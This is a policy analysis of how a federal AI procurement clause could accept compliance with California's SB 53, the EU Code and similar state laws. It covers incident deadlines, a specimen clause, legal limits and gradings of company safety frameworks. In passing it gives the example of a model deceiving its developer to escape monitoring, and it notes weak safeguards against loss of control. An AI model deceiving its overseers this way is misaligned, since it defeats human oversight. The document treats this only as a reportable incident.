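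A developer that chooses to comply through a federal standard violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Suppose Cal OES designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer that had chosen that rule reported an incident on the fifth day. The developer would have broken state law, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. A large developer could then face the civil penalty, but the penalty section lists no fine for smaller ones.

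The developer can leave the arrangement by revoking its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops passing the two tests, but the statute sets no deadline for this and doesn't require Cal OES to monitor the document. It also doesn't give developers a grace period after a revocation.

No designation by Cal OES has been confirmed, and there may have been few candidates. The GSA clause, for example, would probably fail both tests. Its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's, but it covers security incidents that may affect government data, and its purpose is to protect that data. A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring could be a critical safety incident in California without triggering GSA's deadline.

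California's provision also lets Cal OES accept a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send reports to California, so Cal OES might not learn of incidents reported under that rule. A federal drafter might not want to copy this feature, because an agency that accepted SB 53 or EU Code compliance on the same terms would be relying on reports that only Cal OES or the EU's AI Office receives.

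### How the EU and GSA accept other evidence

The AI Act gives codes of practice a fairly weak form of acceptance. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one is presumed to meet its legal duties to the extent that the standard covers them. A code does not create that presumption, so if a US agency presumed that a vendor met the federal condition because it followed the Code, the agency would give the Code an effect that the AI Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Commission can, however, approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, and it must consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

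Under GSA's clause, a contractor may use existing evidence to show that it has vetted its subcontractors. According to Legal 500, the contractor must do due diligence on whether a subcontractor can handle government data. It may document this with attestations from the subcontractor and "existing assurance materials" such as FedRAMP, audit or certification documents, but these do not replace the vetting. Will reports that the standard is "best efforts".

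Those examples don't appear to exclude other material, so a contractor might add a developer's SB 53 framework to the file. Its description of weight security would give some indication of how the company protects valuable data. But a company can write an SB 53 framework without any outside check, so for this purpose it is closer to an attestation than to a FedRAMP authorization or an audit, which usually involves a check by someone outside the company.

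GSA's acceptance of existing federal incident reports, described earlier, is also recent. According to Mondaq, it was absent from the June draft and appeared in the final clause in September. GSA can evidently add acceptance wording within a few months when it sees a reason to.

The clause's disclosure requirement could cause trouble for vendors that rely on the EU Code. As MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains, a contractor must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model to comply with foreign government requirements. The AI Act behind the Code is binding, although the Code itself is voluntary and the EU is not exactly a foreign government. A safeguard that a developer added to follow the Code could therefore earn credit under an acceptance clause and also appear in a disclosure meant to reveal foreign influence. A drafter should specify that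 safety measures taken under the Code do not count against the vendor.

### What OpenAI asked California to accept

OpenAI proposed something much broader than any of these provisions while SB 53 was still a bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter of 11 August to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU Code or entered into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) presented the choice as one between clear national standards and a patchwork of state rules.

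Under the letter's proposal, signing alone would have been enough to satisfy the state's rules. The letter did not require California to check whether a signatory followed the Code, and it set no minimum content for the federal agreement. A company could have agreed to a narrow set of tests with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, and so satisfied state rules on publication and incident reporting that the tests did not cover. PYMNTS described the proposal as treating signatories as "presumptively compliant". That description is milder than the letter, which gave the state no way to rebut a signatory's compliance.

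Lehane's best argument is that national bodies can do safety reviews that a state cannot, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason for California to use CAISI's results. But it gives little support for federal agencies accepting SB 53 compliance, because it implies that the federal government is better placed than California to judge whether a model is dangerous. SB 53 doesn't provide such a judgement, and an agency that could call on CAISI would have less need of one from California.

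Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later without the provision OpenAI wanted. The law accepts only federal documents, and only for incident reporting. It doesn't mention the EU Code, though a framework must describe how the developer incorporates international standards.

### Four ways to write the clause

These examples suggest four designs for a federal clause, which differ in how much the agency gives up.

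| Design | Effect on the vendor | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | SB 53 compliance or a Code signature meets the whole federal condition | OpenAI's request to California |
| Rebuttable presumption | The agency assumes the vendor meets the condition unless evidence shows otherwise | EU harmonised standards |
| Element-by-element acceptance | Compliance counts only for the parts of the condition that the other text covers well enough | California's provision for federal incident rules |
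| Reuse of evidence | The vendor must meet every part, but may prove it with documents it already has | GSA's vetting of subcontractors |

Full substitution is the easiest option for everyone to administer and saves vendors the most work, but it removes any federal requirement that the other text lacks. In the nine-part condition used earlier, the agency would lose 72-hour incident notice, warning of framework changes and access to test results.

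Under a rebuttable presumption, an agency can still object, but it needs evidence to do so, and most of that evidence is with the developer, Cal OES or the AI Office. Without a separate right to see the unredacted framework and test results, the agency would rarely learn enough to rebut the presumption, which would then work much like full substitution.

Accepting the two texts element by element gives very different results for each. Under California's test, the EU Code would probably pass for thresholds, testing and mitigations. It would also pass for weight security if it covered the attackers the agency worried about. It might pass for internal use and independent assessment, depending on how the agency viewed the late reporting and the exceptions. Based on the earlier comparison, SB 53 would not pass for any of the nine parts.

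An individual company's framework could still satisfy contract conditions that compliance with SB 53 alone does not. If a developer has promised in its framework to test every model for the ability to help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that exceeds a stated threshold, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise until it changes the text. The agency could accept the promise as meeting the conditions on testing and mitigations. The agency would then be judging one company's framework, with SB 53 as a reason to expect the company to follow it.

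Reuse of evidence is the most cautious design. SB 53 allows a limited form of it for its own transparency report. A developer can meet that requirement by including the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that companies release with a new model. In a federal contract, the vendor would avoid writing another document, but agency staff would still have to read the existing one and decide whether it was good enough. Agencies with few AI specialists would find this hard, although they have the most to gain from acceptance.

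For the nine-part condition, the agency would probably do best to accept the Code for the parts where it requires an outcome, take an SB 53 framework as evidence of what the company has promised, and write its own terms for everything the company owes the buyer.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an invented illustration, made by reversing the Californian provision. The "framework condition" is the nine-part example.

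> (a) The agency may designate SB 53 or the safety chapter of the EU Code for any part of the framework condition if its requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, that part.
>
> (b) A vendor that intends to meet a part through a designated text shall declare this to the contracting officer and name the developer whose compliance it relies on.
>
> (c) After the declaration, the agency shall treat the vendor as meeting that part to the extent that the developer meets the standards of the designated text.
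>
> (d) If the developer fails to meet those standards, the vendor is in breach of this contract.
>
> (e) The agency shall withdraw a designation if the text no longer passes the test in paragraph (a).

The main addition to California's scheme is naming the developer in paragraph (b), which a federal clause needs because the vendor may be an integrator. The declaration should be compatible with GSA's rule against requiring certifications, since the vendor only states which optional route it has chosen. If GSA also wanted a signed statement of compliance, an agency head could approve that certification requirement in writing under 41 U.S.C. 1304, the statute behind the rule.

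Paragraph (d) could make some vendors reluctant to use the clause and lead them to write the extra document instead. Under the specimen, a failure that already exposes a large developer to a California penalty could also lead to termination of a federal contract and, in bad cases, to liability under the False Claims Act. The Act allows triple damages against contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a claim can be false because the contractor left out its violation of a material requirement. A vendor that billed for a model while hiding the developer's breach might therefore owe several times what the government had lost.

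### The specimen in four events

Suppose the developer's framework had committed it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, and the developer now changes that to testing once a year. If the agency had accepted the original promise because SB 53 required the developer to keep it, the specimen would offer no protection. The developer would still meet SB 53 by publishing the new text and following it, and the agency would have no ground to withdraw the designation, because California's law hasn't changed. The developer might be in breach of the Code, which requires its framework to remain state-of-the-art, but the agency would have to find out. GSA's seven-day notice of weaker guardrails might not help, because it covers changes to the model rather than to policy.

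The agency could fix this by attaching a dated copy of the framework to the contract. A later version would count only if it were at least as strict. The vendor would have to give 30 days' notice before the developer raised a threshold, removed a safeguard or tested less often, but the developer could still improve its framework without permission. Many companies reserve the right to revise their policies, so the contract should also override any wording in the framework that reserves that right. GSA's clause already overrides vendors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq.

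In the next case, California amends SB 53. If the legislature raised the threshold for a frontier model, the law might no longer cover a vendor's developer. The vendor could still use the specimen, because a developer can meet the standards of a law that doesn't bind it. California's provision letting developers meet standards stated in federal guidance relies on the same idea. If the legislature weakened a duty that the agency relied on, paragraph (e) would require the agency to withdraw the designation, but someone would first have to notice the change. A fixed review date would help, perhaps soon after the Department of Technology sends its yearly recommendations to the legislature.

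Tightening SB 53 could be unfair to vendors that have already signed federal contracts. Newsom's panel has recommended a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. If California adopted it and the specimen followed the law as amended, a vendor that had agreed to a 15-day deadline would breach its federal contract by reporting on the third day, even though it had neither negotiated the change nor received anything in return. If the specimen referred to SB 53 as it stood at signing, the vendor would have to meet California's 48-hour deadline, but its federal contract would still allow 15 days.

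A court might also block SB 53, possibly on First Amendment grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they define and moderate certain kinds of content. If the contract required the vendor to "comply with SB 53", the vendor could stop publishing its framework and argue that it was still complying, because the law no longer required anything. The specimen avoids this by referring to the standards in the law's text. Because the vendor has agreed to those standards by contract, the agency can generally enforce them even if California cannot.

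The agency could no longer rely on the Attorney General to bring cases, though, and the statute's ban on misleading statements might lapse too. If a court ruled against one part of SB 53, the law's severability provision would leave the rest in force, so the specimen clause should not end automatically after such a ruling. It could instead let the contracting officer ask for more evidence on the affected parts.

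In the last case, the developer leaves the EU Code, which it presumably can do because signing is voluntary. If the agency had accepted a signature as enough, the vendor would fall out of compliance that day, even if the developer had changed nothing about its models. Under the specimen's wording, the developer could leave and still meet the Code's standards, but it might stop sending the AI Office the reports that made it possible to check this. It might also have a good reason to leave, such as moving to a harmonised standard.

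The specimen needs a notice period and a grace period here, such as five business days for the vendor to tell the agency and 60 days to show that it meets the federal condition directly. During that time, a provision in the current GSA clause that Will quotes would give the agency some protection, because it lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time". An integrator would need the developer to promise prompt notice, or it would miss the five-day deadline through no fault of its own.

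### When SB 53 yields to a federal contract

Under Section 5(d) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. An acceptance clause would not normally trigger this exception, because a contract that relies on compliance with SB 53 does not conflict with the act. If "strictly" means that the developer cannot obey both, a federal condition that is merely weaker or stricter than SB 53 would not conflict with it either.

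Other terms in the same contract can undermine an acceptance clause. For example, a defence agency might buy a special version of a model and forbid the developer from publishing anything about it. If SB 53 requires a transparency report for that version, the developer cannot publish even a redacted one. The duty to publish then gives way to the contract, so the developer is still "in compliance with SB 53". A clause that accepts such compliance would therefore give the developer credit for a report that the contract prevented it from publishing.

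This is circular because the federal government would be relying on a state law to impose a duty that its own contract had removed. One added sentence would fix the problem by providing that a duty does not count as met if SB 53 excuses the developer from it because of a federal contract. The agency could then require the developer to give it the missing report confidentially.

The exception in Section 5(d) covers contracts with the frontier developer itself. It appears not to apply if an integrator holds the federal contract and buys the model from the developer. California law could then require the developer to publish what its subcontract forbids it to publish. The integrator would have to rely on federal preemption, which SB 53 recognizes separately in Section 5(e).

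How far a state may regulate federal contractors is an old dispute. *State Regulation of Federal Contractors* (Rubenstein, 2020) examines it through the companies that service more than $1 trillion in federal student loans for the Department of Education, after several states passed laws to protect borrowers from them. The Supreme Court set one clear limit in *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), holding that Arkansas could not require a contractor to get a state licence before building on an Air Force base, because this would let the state second-guess the federal government's choice of contractor. California therefore could not make SB 53 compliance a qualification for federal work, but the case does not stop a federal agency from choosing to do so.

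SB 53's definitions could create another loop. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to them each year, it must align them with definitions in federal law or regulation, so far as that serves the act's purposes. If GSA adopted California's definition of a frontier developer, including any later amendments, each government could end up relying on the other to define the term. GSA could avoid this by copying the definition into its own clause.

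### Authority to impose the condition

Accepting SB 53 or the Code is lawful only if the government may impose the underlying condition. Presidents who impose conditions on contractors by order usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. It lets the president prescribe policies that carry out the act, whose purpose is an economical and efficient system for buying goods and services. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President Carter that withheld larger contracts from companies exceeding his wage and price guidelines. The court asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, and found that it did because it could lower prices.

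Courts have since disagreed about how close the link must be. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept injunctions against the mandate in place, at least for the parties before them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but vacated that decision as moot after the mandate ended. The judges who ruled against the mandate objected, broadly, that the president was using contracts to govern the health of contractors' workers.

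A framework condition should be easier to defend, because it concerns the product the government is buying. An agency has an ordinary commercial interest in knowing that a model has been tested and that no one has tampered with its weights. The part on internal use is the weakest, which would govern how the developer uses its models in-house, perhaps before the government buys anything. GSA could argue that an uncontrolled internal model might corrupt the one it buys. A court that took the narrow view in the vaccine cases might not accept that argument, so a drafter could limit the internal-use part to risks that may affect the model supplied.

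Procurement conditions also cannot override other federal statutes. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law. If Congress passed a preemption law that also restricted federal contract terms, GSA could not use an acceptance clause to avoid those restrictions.

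Competition law limits the clause. Under 41 U.S.C. 3306, an agency may include restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or the law authorizes. A solicitation that accepted only SB 53 or Code compliance would exclude a capable vendor whose developer was too small to be covered by SB 53 and had not signed the Code. That vendor could file a bid protest, and the agency would struggle to explain why it needed compliance with either one when equivalent evidence would do. The specimen clause should therefore let any vendor meet the framework condition directly.

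The rules for commercial products favour acceptance. Part 12 of the FAR aims to bring government purchases closer to normal commercial terms, and a framework that a company already publishes for everyone fits that aim better than one written only for the federal government. The standard clause for commercial products, FAR 52.212-4, has long required contractors to comply with the state laws that apply to their performance. For some frontier developers, this may already make a breach of SB 53 a breach of contract. But the clause doesn't let compliance with SB 53 satisfy any other contract condition.

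### Fixed and moving references

If California tightens its deadline, a dynamic reference follows the amendment, while a static reference keeps the text as it stood on a given date. Federal publishing rules also affect the choice between them. Under 1 CFR Part 51, an agency can incorporate an outside publication into a federal regulation with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register, and the publication must be reasonably available to the people it affects. The incorporation covers only the edition the Director approved, so later revisions do not become part of the regulation until the agency updates it.

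These rules would apply to outside publications such as the EU Code. If GSA wrote a framework condition into the GSAR through formal rulemaking and incorporated the Code's safety chapter, the contract standard would remain the July 2025 text until GSA amended the rule. Agencies can incorporate state law the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency incorporates California districts' air-pollution rules into its own rules for offshore sources, and has to update its rules when the districts change theirs.

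Part 51 probably doesn't cover a class deviation that GSA posts online, or a term in a single contract, because neither becomes part of the Code of Federal Regulations. GSA could therefore use a dynamic reference more easily in the current clause than in a permanent rule. According to the memorandum by Koses, GSA may have to publish proposed GSAR revisions for comment under 41 U.S.C. 1707, and it gives contractors appropriate consideration when it adds a change to an existing contract. A dynamic reference would be quick but hard to reconcile with these principles, because it would let California or the Commission change a contractor's federal duties without GSA seeking comment or giving consideration.

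With a static reference, the agency could still be accepting a 2025 text in 2029, after California and the EU had both replaced theirs. The best compromise may be to name a dated version and require GSA to decide, within perhaps 90 days of any amendment, whether to accept the new version for future contracts. Vendors with existing contracts could choose to switch to a newly accepted version. GSA would need staff for these reviews, but without them no federal official would have decided that the current text was good enough.

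### Leaving the decision to California or Brussels

An agency that relies on another body's rules may also be giving away a decision that Congress assigned to it. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks competitors needed to use, and it delegated much of that decision to state commissions. The D.C. Circuit held that this delegation was unlawful. An agency may normally delegate to its own subordinates, but it may delegate to outsiders, whether private bodies or other governments, only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress permitted it. The court worried that delegating to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable for a decision, and that outsiders may not share the agency's national perspective.

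Under the same opinion, an agency may gather facts from outsiders and take their advice. It may also make its approval conditional on another government's decision, if that decision is reasonably connected to the agency's own. The court cited a case about Fire Island in New York, where the federal official in charge of the national seashore could require a driver to get a permit from the local town before granting a federal one.

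This allowance fits SB 53 poorly. The town on Fire Island decided whether to issue a permit, but California doesn't approve or reject frontier frameworks, so an agency that treated SB 53 compliance as conclusive would mostly be deferring to the vendor. The state's new scheme for certifying independent verification organisations might eventually produce a judgement that an agency could use, though the state would be certifying the verifier, not the model.

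The Code is a closer fit in one way, because the AI Office receives the reports and can act on them. But the office does not approve a signatory's framework either. The court's examples were state, local and tribal governments, and a challenger would point out that a foreign regulator is even less likely to share an American agency's perspective.

The delegation objection is still fairly weak against a carefully drafted clause. If GSA reads the July 2025 Code, finds that it meets parts of the federal condition and adopts that version, GSA has made the decision. Contracting officers must also decide for themselves whether a vendor is responsible enough to receive an award, and an acceptance clause need not change that. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection to the FCC's use of a private company to help run a subsidy fund, because the company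 advised the FCC, which kept the power to decide.

The risk is greatest if the agency combines full substitution with a dynamic reference, because it would then have to accept whatever California or the Commission later wrote and could not refuse a vendor whose framework had become inadequate. Paragraph (c) of the specimen has a milder form of this problem, because the agency "shall" treat the vendor as meeting the designated part. Changing "shall" to "may" would leave the decision to the contracting officer, but vendors would lose some of the certainty that makes acceptance worth having. A safer version would keep "shall", refer to a dated text, and let the officer end the acceptance by giving written reasons.

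## How much duplicated work acceptance would save

A developer that sells in California, New York, Illinois and the EU will soon have to produce safety documents for all four, and a federal framework condition would add a fifth set. The case for accepting an existing set is strongest if each federal agency would otherwise write its own condition. Two agencies might define a dangerous level of biological capability differently, so the developer would have to test the same model twice. Few people can run those tests, and they would have less time for the next model. Separate documents also add legal risk. A developer that describes its safeguards in five places may contradict itself, and SB 53 penalizes misleading statements about safeguards.

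A single government-wide condition would remove much of this duplication even without an acceptance clause. Only the further savings should be attributed to acceptance, and their size depends on how much the existing duties overlap.

### The New York and Illinois laws

The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer. Governor Hochul said that it built on California's law to create "a unified benchmark", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The main differences are that New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS)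 and renew it every two years. Large developers must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same 72-hour deadline, a yearly disclosure statement and similar fees. From 2028 it also requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as the most significant difference from the California and New York laws, neither of which requires one.

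Neither of the newer laws accepts compliance with SB 53 or the EU Code as a substitute for its own requirements. Both state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. By contrast, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would, as introduced, deem a developer compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar framework. A developer with its own safety protocol could also qualify for the bill's liability protection by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code's safety requirements.

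### Counting the duties

The table lists a large developer's recurring duties under the four existing texts and the nine-part specimen condition. It draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the other two state acts, and the European Commission's safety chapter. "IEMA" is the Illinois emergency management agency. The table leaves out the 24-hour warning of imminent danger to life, which is the same in all three states.

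| Document | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code | Specimen federal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Own website; changes within 30 days | Same | Same, from 2028 | AI Office, 5 business days after approval | Agency, on request |
| Report on each model | Own website, by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later | Agency, test results on request |
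| Internal-use summary | Cal OES, usually every 3 months | DFS, usually every 3 months | IEMA, usually every 3 months | None separate | None separate |
| Incident report | Cal OES, 15 days | DFS, 72 hours | IEMA and Attorney General, 72 hours | AI Office, 2 to 15 days | Agency, 72 hours |
| Independent review | None | None | IEMA and Attorney General, 30 days after the developer receives the audit | Part of the model report | Agency, no date set |
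| Disclosure statement | None | DFS, every 2 years | IEMA, every year | None | None |
| Advance notice of framework changes | None | None | None | None | Agency, 30 days before |

That makes 18 existing duties (four in California, five in New York, six in Illinois and three under the Code), and the specimen would add five. In principle, a developer could meet all 23 with eight documents: one for each row, plus a second disclosure statement, because New York and Illinois each prescribe their own form.

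The framework is the easiest document to reuse across regimes. All three states require the developer to publish it on its own website, so one page can satisfy all of them without an acceptance clause. New York requires a description "in detail", so a careful developer would write to that standard. The developer could send the same text to the AI Office if the text also covered the Code's additional risks and commitments.

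The model report takes more work. All three states accept a system card, but the Code's Model Report is far more detailed and mostly confidential. A developer would probably write the Code's report first and cut it down to a system card for publication.

A developer could use the same text for its incident reports, but the rules don't always require reports for the same events. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, while the Code also covers events such as serious harm to property or the environment. After an incident that met every definition, the developer might have to notify six offices, including the federal agency, some of them within two or three days. (CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the enrolled act specifies 72 hours.) Duplication would be most disruptive right after an incident, because the staff writing the notices might also be trying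 to contain the model.

New York, like California, can let a developer report under an equivalent federal rule, but the developer must send New York a copy of each report at the same time. A federal clause could do the reverse and accept the report written for New York if the agency receives a copy within 72 hours. The developer would write only one report, and the agency would not have to rely on DFS to forward it.

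This count treats a short disclosure form and a long Model Report as equal, so it measures overlap rather than the amount of work. It also assumes that nobody requires an incompatible format. New York could use its rulemaking authority under the RAISE Act to require something the other texts do not.

### What would remain under each design

The specimen requires five documents: a framework, test results, an independent assessment, incident notices and advance notices of framework changes. The next table shows what a vendor that has signed the Code would still have to supply under each of the four acceptance clause designs.

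| Design | Documents the agency still receives | Documents the vendor must newly write |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptance, agency's own format | 5 | Up to 5 |
| Full substitution | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 0, unless the agency rebuts it | 0 at first |
| Element-by-element acceptance | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Reuse of evidence | 5 | 1 or 2 |

The vendor would always have to write the advance notice under the last two designs, because no existing text requires one. The vendor might also need a new independent assessment if it had used an exception in the Code or the agency found the existing assessment too weak.

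Reuse of evidence would therefore save nearly as much writing as full substitution, and the agency would still receive all five documents. Most of the saving comes from accepting existing documents, which the agency can do without accepting that the vendor complies with anything. This favours a clause that only allows reuse. Element-by-element acceptance would, however, give vendors more certainty, which the count doesn't measure. Under reuse, a contracting officer could read the framework, decide that its thresholds were too high, and ask for changes.

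A vendor that relied only on SB 53 would save less under element-by-element acceptance, because compliance with SB 53 would not satisfy any of the nine parts. The vendor would also need permission to reuse its documents.

The independent assessment may be the most expensive of the five. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the Illinois rules will limit the pool of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A federal condition that required a different audit would draw on the same few firms. From 2028, an agency could avoid this by accepting the Illinois audit as evidence, although the auditor only has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law and the developer's own framework. An acceptance clause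 limited to SB 53 and the Code would leave out the only state law that requires an independent check of compliance.

Having states accept federal rules instead might remove more duties. California and New York can accept federal rules only for incident reporting, but Illinois can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document for its whole act. The federal text must require equivalent incident reporting, risk management and independent audits. A text that met those requirements could replace up to six Illinois duties, one more than the specimen would create. The specimen would not qualify because it doesn't require audits of incident reporting.

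### One framework or several

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a company using one document for several regimes. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It had also said in 2025 that it intended to sign the EU Code. The company keeps a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has used since 2023 to explain how it manages extreme risks. A federal clause would have to specify which of the two documents counted.

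One company's choice is weak evidence about the others, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) suggests that a shared document is practical. The draft is written as if by a hypothetical developer and is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who compared several companies' frameworks with the Code and found a great deal of alignment. Neither source shows that a regulator would find any particular framework adequate, but both make it seem less likely that a developer would have to start again for each government.

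A developer that already uses one framework for several regulators has very little extra work to do if a federal agency asks for a copy, but much more if the agency insists on its own headings and definitions. How much work acceptance would save therefore depends mainly on how far the federal condition would otherwise have differed from what other regulators require.

### What the cost figures measure

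Nobody can yet measure how much work acceptance would save, because no federal framework condition is known to exist. The nearest evidence is Latham & Watkins' advice on adding Illinois to a compliance programme built for California and New York. The firm expects the framework, transparency and incident-reporting duties to need "only modest adjustments", with no significant new spending for more than a year. This is the firm's judgement, and it excludes the audit. But it suggests that complying with another regime takes little extra work if its text is nearly the same, so acceptance would save little compared with a federal condition that copied the state wording.

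Acceptance would not change state fees either. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of running their AI laws, and neither statute sets a dollar amount.

Official estimates usually don't measure how much duplicated work acceptance would save. The fiscal analyses that accompany state bills generally estimate the cost to the state, not to the companies it regulates. The Paperwork Reduction Act does generally require federal agencies to estimate the hours a new information requirement will take if it applies to ten or more people or companies. But an estimate for the current GSA clause would cover its data-handling and notice duties, which have little to do with a safety framework. If GSA proposed a framework condition, it could publish one estimate with acceptance and one without. The difference would be the estimate of saved work that the debate now lacks.

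Industry's comments on the GSA clause show concern about its burdens in general. In July 2026, contractors thought the draft had improved but needed further reforms (Robles, 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to Will. After GSA issued the final clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market. The clause doesn't require a framework, so these complaints are weak evidence of how much a framework condition would cost.

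The largest figure in the wider debate, $600 billion, cannot support a claim about contract paperwork. It comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government that much through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws generally, in a year when CCIA counted 131 enacted, and an acceptance clause would leave them all in force.

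### Few developers, many contractors

The total saving may be small because the laws cover so few companies. Suppose they covered ten developers, and each would otherwise need five more employees, each costing $500,000 a year, to meet a separate federal condition. Acceptance would then save each developer $2.5 million a year, or $25 million in total. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the saving. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $2.5 million is 0.5% of revenue, and for one with revenue of $20 billion, it is about 0.01%. A saving that small would not justify giving up test results or incident notices.

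Contractors that build on other companies' models would also do some of the duplicated work. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expect that most New York businesses will fall outside the law but may still feel its effects through vendor diligence and risk management. Federal contracts could have a similar effect, since GSA already holds contractors responsible for models they do not control. If a hundred integrators sold products built on the same model, each might have to ask the model's developer for the same framework and test results. The developer would have to answer a hundred requests, and small integrators might struggle to get a response.

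The EU Code's transparency chapter offers a partial remedy by letting companies that build on a signatory's model request additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Freshfields reports that the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it. An integrator that sells only to US agencies may not be able to use this right, and would then need an equivalent term in its contract with the developer.

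Acceptance would help integrators most with the published framework, because they could cite it without the developer's help. It would help less with incident notices and unredacted test results, which only the developer can supply. GSA could reduce both kinds of work by collecting each developer's documents once and letting other agencies and integrators rely on that copy. In Illinois, IEMA must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. As a starting point, a contracting officer could use that list to check whether a developer regards itself as covered.

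Smaller vendors that train their own models would gain the least because they have no existing framework to reuse. They would have to write one, while their largest competitors could submit a copy of theirs. Limiting the federal condition to models with dangerous capabilities would reduce the burden on small businesses more than an acceptance clause would.

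## How strong the companies' frameworks are and how they have changed

Reusing a vendor's framework saves an agency work, but the agency takes the document as the company wrote it, so reuse is worthwhile only if the document is reasonably good and stays that way. Two groups have graded the frameworks since late 2025, and one researcher has traced how their wording changes between versions.

### What the gradings found

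Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They compared each framework with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and justified each of the 780 scores in writing. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

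Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The last column below shows what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best existing provision for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
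| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

A company that combined the best provisions from every framework would score 54% overall, three times the median, so many companies could do much better by copying their peers. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out the methods yet. The case for California not setting detailed standards is therefore fairly good for risk thresholds but much weaker for governance.

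Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a process to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company reached 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. An agency relying on these frameworks would learn little about the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack.

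Several frameworks also make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 let the company consider how much risk a model added compared with rivals' models. If a federal agency accepted such a commitment, the company could lower the safeguards on the model the agency had bought because a competitor had been careless.

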